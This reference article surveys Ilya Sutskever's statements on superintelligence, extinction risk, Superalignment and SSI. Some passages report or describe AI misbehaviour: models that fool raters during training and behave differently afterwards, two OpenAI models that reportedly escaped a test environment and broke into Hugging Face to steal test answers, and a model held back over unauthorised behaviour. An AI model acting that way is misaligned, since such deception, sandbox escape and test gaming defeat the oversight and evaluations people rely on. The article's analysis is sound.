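# Ilya Sutskever's public statements on superintelligence and extinction risk

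## Who Ilya Sutskever is and how his views can be known

Ilya Sutskever (born 1986) is a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company OpenAI in 2015 and was its chief scientist until 2024. After leaving, he started Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which he now runs. He has warned that AI much smarter than people could end human control over the future or kill everyone, and he is trying to build such AI. Commentators have read a lot into his actions, especially his vote in November 2023 to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

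### Research and career

Sutskever studied at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal weights. In 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, a network that identified the object in a photograph. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the correct label for about 15% of the test pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Until then most computer-vision researchers had designed by hand the features their programs looked for, but within a few years most had switched to neural networks.

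Google bought Hinton's small company and hired Sutskever, who worked there with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le on sequence-to-sequence learning. One network reads a sentence word by word and compresses it into a list of numbers, and a second network turns the numbers into a new sentence, such as a French translation of an English one. Mollman (2023) writes in *Who is Ilya Sutskever* that the work helped show that the pattern recognition AlexNet showed on images could also work on language.

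Sutskever left for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at the end of 2015. He later testified that he had turned down a $6 million annual salary at Google to do so (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). At OpenAI he played a key role in the GPT models, which learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. These models led to ChatGPT in late 2022.

He had also argued early that progress would depend on scale, meaning ever more computing power. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, he wrote that the organisation would have to raise its hardware spending exponentially each year, and that he saw reason to think less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for human-level AI. A month later, an OpenAI program beat an elite human player at a video game. Sutskever recalled in court in 2026 that the founders then realised they would "need a big computer",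 one comparable to the human brain. Piedmont Exedra (2026), which reported that testimony, also quotes him comparing the change in OpenAI's models between 2017 and 2024 to "the difference between an ant and a cat". Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the most able humans across almost all such tasks. Mollman notes that Sutskever distinguishes between the two, and that in 2023 he believed superintelligence could arrive within ten years. His remarks about AGI are therefore not necessarily about superintelligence, which worries him most.

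Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. To align ChatGPT and its successors, companies used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare several answers to the same prompt. Developers train a second model to predict which answers the raters prefer, then adjust the chatbot's model until its answers score well on that prediction. RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a system knows far more than its raters, they may reward answers that only look right. Sutskever's work on aligning superintelligence started from this problem.

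Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, which people could survive. Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike named both dangers in July 2023, when they announced Superalignment, OpenAI's project on aligning superintelligence.

People in the field often ask one another for their "p(doom)", an informal term for the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. These figures are hard to compare because speakers differ on what counts as doom and on what they take as given. Two researchers with the same views can therefore report very different figures. Suppose both see a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century. If someone does, both see a 10% chance that everyone dies and a further 30% chance that people survive but permanently lose control. Neither expects an AI catastrophe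 otherwise. One researcher reports the chance of extinction from AI this century, which is half of 10%, or 5%. The other reports the chance of either disaster if superintelligence is built, which is 40%.

### The vote to remove Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, by a vote of 4–0. Sutskever was one of the four, and he told Altman the news. The board's only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Mollman cited a Bloomberg report in which anonymous sources called AI safety central to the dispute. They said Sutskever and Altman disagreed over how quickly to commercialise generative AI and what to do about harm to the public. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, assumed that fear had motivated Sutskever and asked what had scared him "enough to want to fire" Altman, Fortune (2023) reported.

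By Monday Sutskever had changed sides. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reports that he said he "deeply regrets" his role and threatened to quit unless the board resigned. Hundreds of employees were saying they would leave for Microsoft, and five days after the firing, the board, including Sutskever, voted to bring Altman back. When a lawyer asked him in 2026 why he had reversed himself, he said he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary," an American football term for a desperate last throw.

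Much of what is now known about his reasons comes from his testimony in Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, before the trial. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, asked him for supporting evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. The memo opened with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever testified that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

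The sections of the memo that OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, took Sutskever through are about management, and none mentions extinction. One deals with Altman telling him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Another alleges that Altman subtly retaliated against Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, after she gave him critical feedback. A third faults Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands from Dario Amodei, who later left and co-founded a rival company, Anthropic. Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have its president, Greg Brockman, fired.

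One item does touch on safety. Its heading accuses Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the "DSB". This stands for Deployment Safety Board, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a digest of an article in The Atlantic. The product at issue was GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial model. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo has contended that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Sutskever's own evidence was thin. He testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the board, and he realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review. He had believed what Murati told him. At most, Sutskever was accusing Altman of lying about a procedure for releasing a product, without claiming that the product might end humanity.

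### Whether he gave extinction as a reason

The closest he comes is a phrase about safe AGI, but news outlets disagree about whether it comes from the memo or his testimony. Piedmont Exedra reports that he accused Altman in the memo of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports it as testimony that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. The opening charge that Molo read aloud in the deposition has no such clause, which slightly favours Reuters' account. In both versions, safety was among his concerns. The reasoning is that a company whose leader lies to his executives is badly placed to do anything difficult, such as building AGI safely. That is a safety argument, but someone could accept it and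 still think extinction very unlikely.

Another exchange in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* counts against the more dramatic reading of the vote, that Sutskever believed OpenAI was about to build something lethal. After the firing, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Toner replied that destroying it could be consistent with the company's mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would agree, but that at the time his answer was definitely no. If he had thought the company was about to build something lethal, he would presumably have been more willing to let it collapse. That weekend he also opposed a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and hand Anthropic the leadership, though he said the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He gave no safety argument for or against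 the merger and said, "I just didn't want to."

Toner's account of the board's reasons is similar to the memo's. According to Fortune (2026), she testified that there was "no one single cause" and cited concerns about Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight.

The silence on extinction should not carry too much weight, because witnesses answer the questions lawyers ask, and these lawyers were arguing about a charity's obligations and a chief executive's dismissal. At the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told them, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Sutskever also had some financial reason to go easy on OpenAI, although he stood by the charge of lying. He put his holding in the company at about $7 billion, and he had said in the deposition that it was probably paying his legal fees. The testimony shows only that he attributed the vote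 to Altman's conduct under oath and, as far as has been reported, did not claim that fear of extinction drove it.

Metz (2024) reported Sutskever's departure from OpenAI on 14 May 2024 in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned at almost the same time and publicly accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products". Asked under oath why he left, Sutskever said that he "had a big new vision, and it felt more suitable for a new company." At trial he called the Superalignment team's research "the most important work for the long term", and OpenAI disbanded the team shortly after he left. He may well have been unhappy about safety at OpenAI, but he did not give that as his reason for leaving.

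### Weighing the kinds of evidence

If votes and resignations are such weak evidence of what Sutskever believes, we have to rely mostly on his words, and some kinds of statement deserve more trust than others.

Sutskever's most deliberate public statements are the texts he signed or co-wrote. He had time to read them and could have declined, so his 2023 signature on a sentence about extinction is good evidence that he was willing to stand behind the claim in public. It is weaker evidence of how strongly he would have put the claim himself, because people who agree on a wording may each have wanted something stronger or weaker, and an outsider cannot tell who contributed which phrase.

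Interviews give Sutskever's own words, often with details that a joint statement would leave out, but he is speaking off the cuff and answering someone else's question. In October 2023 he told MIT Technology Review, "It's obviously important that any superintelligence anyone builds does not go rogue." This shows that he took the danger seriously, but he gave no probability, and "go rogue" could mean anything from a damaging accident to human extinction. A point he repeats to different interviewers over several years deserves more weight than one striking line.

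SSI's name, slogans and other statements are weak evidence of how likely Sutskever thinks catastrophe is. A company that has to attract investors and researchers has commercial reasons to present its goal as enormously important and achievable, whatever its founder thinks of the odds. When asked in the deposition for the purpose of Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever said it was "to do a new and different kind of research", and did not mention safety. He was a guarded witness that day, so the omission may mean little.

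Remarks that Sutskever reportedly made in private are often the most quotable evidence of his views, and the least reliable. The best known is that Altman should not "have the finger on the button for AGI". Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, took it from Karen Hao's article in The Atlantic. According to Slashdot, Hao's reporting drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees and said that Sutskever made the remark to three board members. It is consistent with what he said under oath, so it is probably close to his view at the time. He has since become resigned about who will control AGI. In the deposition he predicted that whoever ends up in charge will most likely be skilled in the ways of power, and he compared the choice to one between politicians. Fortune (2025) retold a story that he had planned a doomsday bunker for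 the arrival of AGI. Neither he nor OpenAI responded to the magazine's request for comment, and we can't tell from other people's accounts how literally he meant the plan. Sutskever learned the limits of second-hand knowledge from his own memo, which relied heavily on Murati. He testified that such knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation".

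## Statements he signed or co-wrote

Sutskever signed or co-wrote three public texts on superintelligence or extinction within seven weeks in 2023, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist. He signed another in July 2026 as head of SSI.

### Oversight without a halt

On 22 May 2023, Sutskever published the OpenAI post *Governance of superintelligence* with Altman and Brockman. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outdo experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They also saw a "possibility of existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, and concluded that the world could not wait for disasters and then react.

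In "Governance of superintelligence", published by OpenAI in May 2023, Sutskever, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a single project for existing efforts to join, or developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. For any project above a set level of capability or computing power, the new agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a system was deployed. Tracking computing power and energy use would help enforce this. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of these rules before individual countries made them mandatory. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave each country to decide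 matters such as what an AI may say.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not want to require licences or audits of this kind for models below the threshold. They thought the risks of AI at the time were similar to those of other internet technologies, so OpenAI's own products would have been exempt.

They also gave two reasons for building superintelligence at all. They expected enormous benefits, and they believed it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop. They argued that because the cost of building it falls every year and more groups are trying, preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

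This argument is hard to reconcile with their proposed limit on yearly growth. An authority that could hold every leading developer to a slow rate of growth could presumably also stop that growth for a while. Developers would have more reason to cheat under a halt, since they would have more to gain from secret progress. But falling costs would undermine either policy, because each year smaller and less visible groups could afford a given level of capability. The argument is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary halt, which the three did not discuss.

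### One sentence about extinction

Eight days later Sutskever signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. The signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and name pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same class. The *Statement on AI Risk* lists Sutskever along with Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. CAIS verified signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so Sutskever almost certainly agreed to sign.

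Two months earlier, Musk and others had signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on the next generation of AI systems. Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. Fortune (2023) observed that many leading figures who had not signed that letter signed the new statement, which had even less nuance. They could sign it because it committed them to so little. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who also signed, points out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that it did not call for a pause or any particular law. It was meant to show people who worried about extinction how many others did too.

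Someone can sign the statement without thinking extinction is likely. A person who puts the chance at 50% can sign it, but so can someone who reasonably worries about a 1% chance, because a 1% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Sutskever's signature therefore shows only that he didn't consider extinction from AI too far-fetched to plan for.

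Critics objected that the statement served the companies whose leaders had signed it. They argued that warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power, and may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, similarly argued that talk of doomsday suited technology companies and hindered regulation of the harm AI was already doing.

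The charge of self-interest fits Sutskever, who had a financial stake in OpenAI, better than it fits some other signatories. Hinton had just left Google, and the signatories included professors of climate science and electrical engineering with no AI company to promote. The exemption Sutskever had endorsed a week earlier is mixed evidence. It would have spared small developers the cost of licences, which counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted rules to drive them out of business, but it would also have exempted OpenAI's existing products.

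On the charge of distraction, CAIS had said in its press release that it was also crucial to address present harms. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted governments to deal with misinformation and malicious use while preparing for more dangerous systems. That is a fair reply in principle, but legislators have limited time, and a sentence only about extinction does not help them decide how to divide it.

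A commercial motive makes a signature weaker evidence of belief, though it doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. The text Sutskever co-wrote five weeks later is more useful for judging his beliefs, because he and his co-author gave an argument.

### The argument for Superalignment

On 5 July 2023 Sutskever and Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, announced the Superalignment team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Sutskever had made the subject his main research focus. Their argument goes as follows:

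1. Superintelligence seems far off, but it could arrive this decade.
2. Its power could lead to humanity's disempowerment or extinction.
3. Current methods of alignment, such as RLHF, rely on people's ability to supervise AI.
4. People will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are.
5. Current methods will therefore not scale to superintelligence, and nobody yet has a way to steer such a system or keep it from going rogue.

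Sutskever and Leike wrote that people "won't" be able to supervise much smarter systems, but only that extinction "could" follow. "Could" is consistent with a one-in-a-thousand chance as well as an even one. They also did not describe how a superintelligence would kill everyone, so a reader could agree that RLHF will fail and still expect the result to be an unreliable product that few people buy.

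They came closest to describing a mechanism in a footnote (B), where they listed other assumptions that might break down. One was that models behave as well after release as they did in training. Another was that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. A model able to do that could give its raters the answers they want until training ends and then act differently, so the developer could not tell from its good ratings whether it was dangerous.

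The claim about supervision is the easiest to dispute, because people can often check work they could not have done themselves, as when a mathematician follows someone else's proof. The claim is most plausible for work that is about as hard to check as to do, such as checking a very long program for a deliberately hidden flaw. Sutskever and Leike hoped to narrow the problem by giving human supervisors AI assistants.

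They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI roughly as good as a person at alignment research, and then use vast computing power to multiply its work. People would have to align only this first system, which they might still be able to supervise. It would help them align a stronger successor, and they would repeat the process until they reached superintelligence.

To train the first system, they wanted AI to help people evaluate other AI, which they called scalable oversight. For instance, one model might point out errors in another's code, so that a person only had to confirm them. The team would also study how a model that people had supervised on easy tasks behaved on tasks people could not supervise. It would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models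 to test whether its methods detected them.

The plan is most fragile at the start, because if the first automated researcher is misaligned and nobody notices, people will trust it to judge its successors. An AI that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable.

Sutskever and Leike gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. In an AXRP interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027. The deadline was not a forecast that superintelligence would exist by then. In footnote A they said they were very uncertain about the speed of progress and had chosen superintelligence over AGI because it was the harder target. In footnote C they defined success as convincing the machine-learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that they had solved the problem. If they could not become highly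 confident in their solutions, they hoped their findings would at least help others plan.

They called the goal "incredibly ambitious" but the problem "tractable". They probably believed they had a good chance of solving it, because setting a public deadline is risky if you privately think you will fail. But some of the optimism may be salesmanship, since the post was also a job advertisement and few researchers would apply to work on a hopeless problem.

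### What became of the plan

In 2023, OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", for use over four years. If its computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. Fortune (2024) also described the pledge as a share of existing resources when it reported the two leaders' departure.

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came out in December 2023. Collin Burns was the first author, and Sutskever and Leike were among the co-authors. The team could not test how well people would supervise a superintelligence, so they had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained a small model, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, to do a task, and had it label new examples. They then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. If GPT-4 only copied the small model,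 it would do no better than the small model.

The researchers measured the gap between the teacher's performance and GPT-4's performance after training on correct labels, and then how much of that gap GPT-4 closed when it was trained on the teacher's labels instead. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of answers right and GPT-4 gets 90% after training on correct labels, then GPT-4 closes half of the gap by getting 75% after training on the teacher's labels.

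"Weak-to-Strong Generalization," a 2023 paper Sutskever co-wrote, tested whether GPT-4 could learn from a much weaker model's answers and still outperform it. On language tasks, plain training on those answers typically recovered about half the performance gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct answers. The figure rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for trusting its own confident answers over the weaker model's. Plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. RLHF depends on this prediction, so the method did worst on the task closest to the team's purpose. The researchers also acknowledged that human mistakes might be easier for a future model to imitate than the weaker model's mistakes were for GPT-4.

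OpenAI probably did not keep its promise on computing power. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported on 21 May that the company had never fulfilled the commitment. Leike had written publicly a few days earlier that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, less than eleven months into the four-year plan, and moved its remaining members to other groups. The team's end is poor evidence on whether the problem was tractable, because OpenAI gave the team neither the time nor, by these accounts, the computing power the plan called for.

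### Prohibition and pacing

Sutskever very probably did not sign the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, published in October 2025. The statement goes much further than that letter, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Mowshowitz lists ten signatories from the top of the front page at launch, including Hinton but not Sutskever. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, so Sutskever's could still be among them, but he was running a company founded to build superintelligence, and his support for banning it would have been major news.

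This would not mean that he thinks the danger is small, since someone can fear both superintelligence and what it would take to stop it, as Sutskever and his co-authors did in May 2023. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected to the 2025 statement on similar grounds. In Mowshowitz's summary of the position, stopping superintelligence would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Ball also could not see how existing research would continue under a ban that lasted until someone had shown superintelligence to be safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had been right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

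Sutskever and Ball both signed the next major statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July. In it, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, which means deliberately limiting its speed, short of a general halt. Nolan explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. They are concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. They fear that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition would keep any one company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment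 and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

In 2023 Sutskever wanted to automate alignment research to make superintelligence safe. Three years later he asked for the means to slow the automation of AI research in general. The two goals are consistent, but anyone enforcing a limit would have to distinguish alignment research from other AI research, and the same AI system could do either.

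Sutskever seems to have signed shortly after the launch. He is not among the prominent names in a copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made on the first day, but Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* named him as a signatory on 30 July.

Notebookcheck also credited him with a comment about CyberGym and ExploitGym, which test whether AI can find and exploit software flaws. Dawn Song, a computer-security researcher and Meta executive, wrote that comment, as both akrolsmir's copy and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* confirm. The mistake probably comes from the layout of the statement's site, which puts each featured comment above its author's name, so it is easy to match a comment with the name before it.

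In his own comment, Sutskever wrote that future AI will be "extraordinarily powerful compared to anything that exists today" and that dealing with it will require unprecedented measures, such as those in the statement. He added that this works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". The call for international action is consistent with the international authority he had proposed in 2023, and it means he was not endorsing a slowdown by the United States alone. He did not explain what a bad implementation would be. He could have meant arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risks and stifle innovation, which Song warned about, or a slowdown that leaves control of AI in a few hands, which Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines feared, or something else.

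Neither the statement nor Sutskever's comment mentions extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, accused the statement's drafters of "softpedaling". He said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or an above 90% chance of destroying civilisation. Mowshowitz replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the vagueness was deliberate, and worth it because people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. That explains the statement's wording, but Sutskever could have been blunter in his own comment. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow down "to survive". Sutskever's comment is a few sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence that he had become less worried about extinction since 2023.

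## What he has said in his own voice and through his company

Sutskever has been more specific in interviews and talks than in the texts he signed, none of which explains how a superintelligence would do harm. Since 2019 he has described much the same danger: a very powerful system that has no ill will toward people but has other priorities.

### What could go wrong

In interviews for the documentary *iHuman* (2019), Sutskever compared how AGI might treat people to how people treat animals. He said people are fond of many animals but do not ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. He expected any AGI that acted on its own behalf to treat people the same way by default. The comparison covers both extinction and disempowerment, since people have wiped out some species and left others alive with no say over their habitat. He did not say which was more likely for humans.

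At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, he gave another reason for worry. He said people could guess what earlier models would do because those models mostly imitated human intuition. He expected models that reason to be much less predictable, and pointed out that the best chess programs already surprise the best human players. But unpredictable reasoning is dangerous mainly when people are also unsure of a system's goals. A grandmaster who cannot predict a chess program's moves can still predict that it will win, because its goal is known.

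Six months later, when the University of Toronto gave him an honorary degree, he told the graduates that AI would one day do everything people can do. He reasoned that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital one should be able to do the same things. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeats the line about AI's future abilities in *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*. Sutskever's argument is that such AI is possible, and it doesn't include a date.

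Sutskever gave his fullest account of the risks of superintelligence in November 2025, in a 90-minute interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. "The whole problem is the power," he said. He said that if a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal, "we might not like the results".

He also described how people could lose control even if every AI were aligned and did what its owner wanted. In his example, everyone has an AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and sends them a short report. The owner reads the report and tells the AI to keep it up. By then, he said, "the person is no longer a participant". He gave no estimate of how likely extinction was, and Patel did not ask for one.

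Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Sutskever mentioned a bunker at a meeting with OpenAI researchers in 2023. When one of them asked what he meant, he said that OpenAI would definitely build one before it released AGI, and that using it would be optional. Hao heard this from a researcher who was there, and two other people told her that Sutskever often spoke of a bunker. According to Hao, he thought governments would want AGI so badly that the scientists behind it would need protection. If he meant it, he was planning for danger from other people. The story is poor evidence that he expected AI to kill everyone, because a bunker would be little use against a superintelligence.

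Hao and Charlie Warzel had earlier reported in The Atlantic that he burned a wooden effigy of an unaligned AI at a company retreat. It was a theatrical way to tell colleagues that alignment mattered, but it doesn't show how likely he thought failure was.

### When it could happen

Patel asked when a system would learn as well as a person and then become superhuman. Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years, or between late 2030 and 2045. In 2023 he and Leike had written that superintelligence could arrive that decade. His timeline may have lengthened slightly since then, although the earlier remark was only about what was possible.

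The range is long because he thought AI companies were missing something. In his view, models "generalize dramatically worse than people", coping badly with situations unlike those in their training. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique, and said that another student who does well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He predicted that the companies' approach would "go some distance and then peter out".

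He soon qualified this on X, writing that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

A year later the original forecast looks doubtful. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer. Sutskever seems to have taken fast progress more seriously by July. *Pacing the Frontier* says leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and his comment on it included "The problem statement is real." He would have had less reason to write that if he were confident that current methods would soon peter out. He does not seem to have given a new range of dates.

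### What would make it safe

Sutskever traces the difficulty of alignment to the same weakness in generalisation. He told Patel that a model's grasp of human values is fragile, and so is its ability to act on them. It may behave kindly in situations its trainers foresaw and differently in one they did not. If researchers learned how people generalise so reliably, they might make AI both more capable and more dependable. This is the closest he has come to explaining in public why SSI's research should help with safety. The explanation is incomplete, because a system that had learned the wrong goal and generalised well would pursue that goal reliably. He admitted that the effects of better generalisation were "still unanswerable".

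He has also changed his description of the goal AI should have. In October 2023 he told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review that he wanted AI to see people the way parents see their children. By the Patel interview he preferred an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier to build than an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. He suggested that people feel some empathy for animals because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself.

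This argument assumes that AI will be sentient, an assumption he did not defend. It also relies on the relationship between humans and animals, which he had used as a warning in 2019. People who empathise with animals still build highways, and he conceded that human empathy for animals might not be strong enough.

Patel also objected that there could eventually be trillions of sentient AIs, so humans would be a tiny share of the beings such a system cared about. Sutskever replied, "It's possible it's not the best criterion," but he wanted it on a short list of ideas that companies could use when the time came. Later in the interview he said the first real superintelligence should care for sentient life, care for people, be democratic, or some combination. Those aims can conflict, and he did not rank them.

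He was more confident that capping the power of the most powerful superintelligence would help, though he did not know how to do it. He expected several developers to build such systems at roughly the same time, and worried most about one running on a continent-sized computer cluster. A cap would limit the damage if a system's values came out slightly wrong. It would set a maximum level, unlike the limit on yearly growth that he co-proposed in 2023. Altman and Brockman, two of his co-authors on that proposal, have since moved closer to the idea. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up.

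Sutskever offered a long-run solution that he said he did not like, in which people could become part AI through something like a far more advanced version of Neuralink, Musk's brain implant. They would then understand whatever their AI understood and stay involved in its decisions. He had already told Heaven in 2023 that many people might choose to become part AI. The implant would address the problem of the owner who only reads reports, but it would still leave out people who refused it.

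### Whether companies are becoming more cautious

Sutskever made one prediction to Patel that can already be checked. He said AI did not yet feel powerful because it made so many mistakes. Once it felt powerful, he predicted, AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety, fierce competitors would work together on it, and governments and the public would want to act. He had predicted the collaboration in an earlier talk, probably his TED talk of October 2023, where he argued that companies would cooperate out of self-interest.

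Events in 2026 mostly support him. Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly and gave the speed of recent progress as one of two reasons, which is the mechanism Sutskever described. On 28 September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Delaying a release costs a company money, so it is better evidence than an essay. But AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and political pressure may have mattered as much as alarm.

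Even if the prediction keeps coming true, it is limited comfort, because it helps only if AI looks powerful before it is dangerous and companies have enough time in between to change course.

### SSI's plan and how he softened it

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). Their founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, describes a "straight-shot" laboratory with one goal and one product. They planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They argued that having no other products would keep their safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*).

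The promise to keep safety ahead means something only if SSI would slow down when safety fell behind, and the founders did not say how to tell when that had happened. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, objected that nobody could meaningfully describe "safe superintelligence". Sutskever had told Ashlee Vance of Bloomberg that he meant safe as in nuclear safety, as opposed to "trust and safety", the technology industry's term for work such as removing abusive posts. He said the system should, at a minimum, not harm humanity on a large scale. This clarifies which harms he meant, but nuclear engineers know what makes a reactor fail and can design against it, and nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligence.

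He also told Vance that SSI would do nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence. When Patel asked in November 2025 whether the plan was still a straight shot, he said "Maybe" and gave two reasons for changing it. The practical one was that superintelligence might take a long time. The other was that people cannot imagine powerful AI from reading essays about it, so "you've got to be showing the thing". He said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance.

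Patel argued for early release on different grounds, saying that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer because people used them, found failures and fixed them. Sutskever answered that even a straight shot would have involved a gradual release, and that the open question was what SSI should release first. He now pictures superintelligence more as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it than as a finished expert, so in his view some of the learning has to happen after release.

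His reasons are plausible, but they make SSI more like the companies it set out to differ from. As Patel pointed out, OpenAI and Anthropic also say that releasing weaker systems helps the public prepare. The change would also suit SSI because it has no revenue and may have to wait up to 20 years.

### Nvidia's investment and reports of a model

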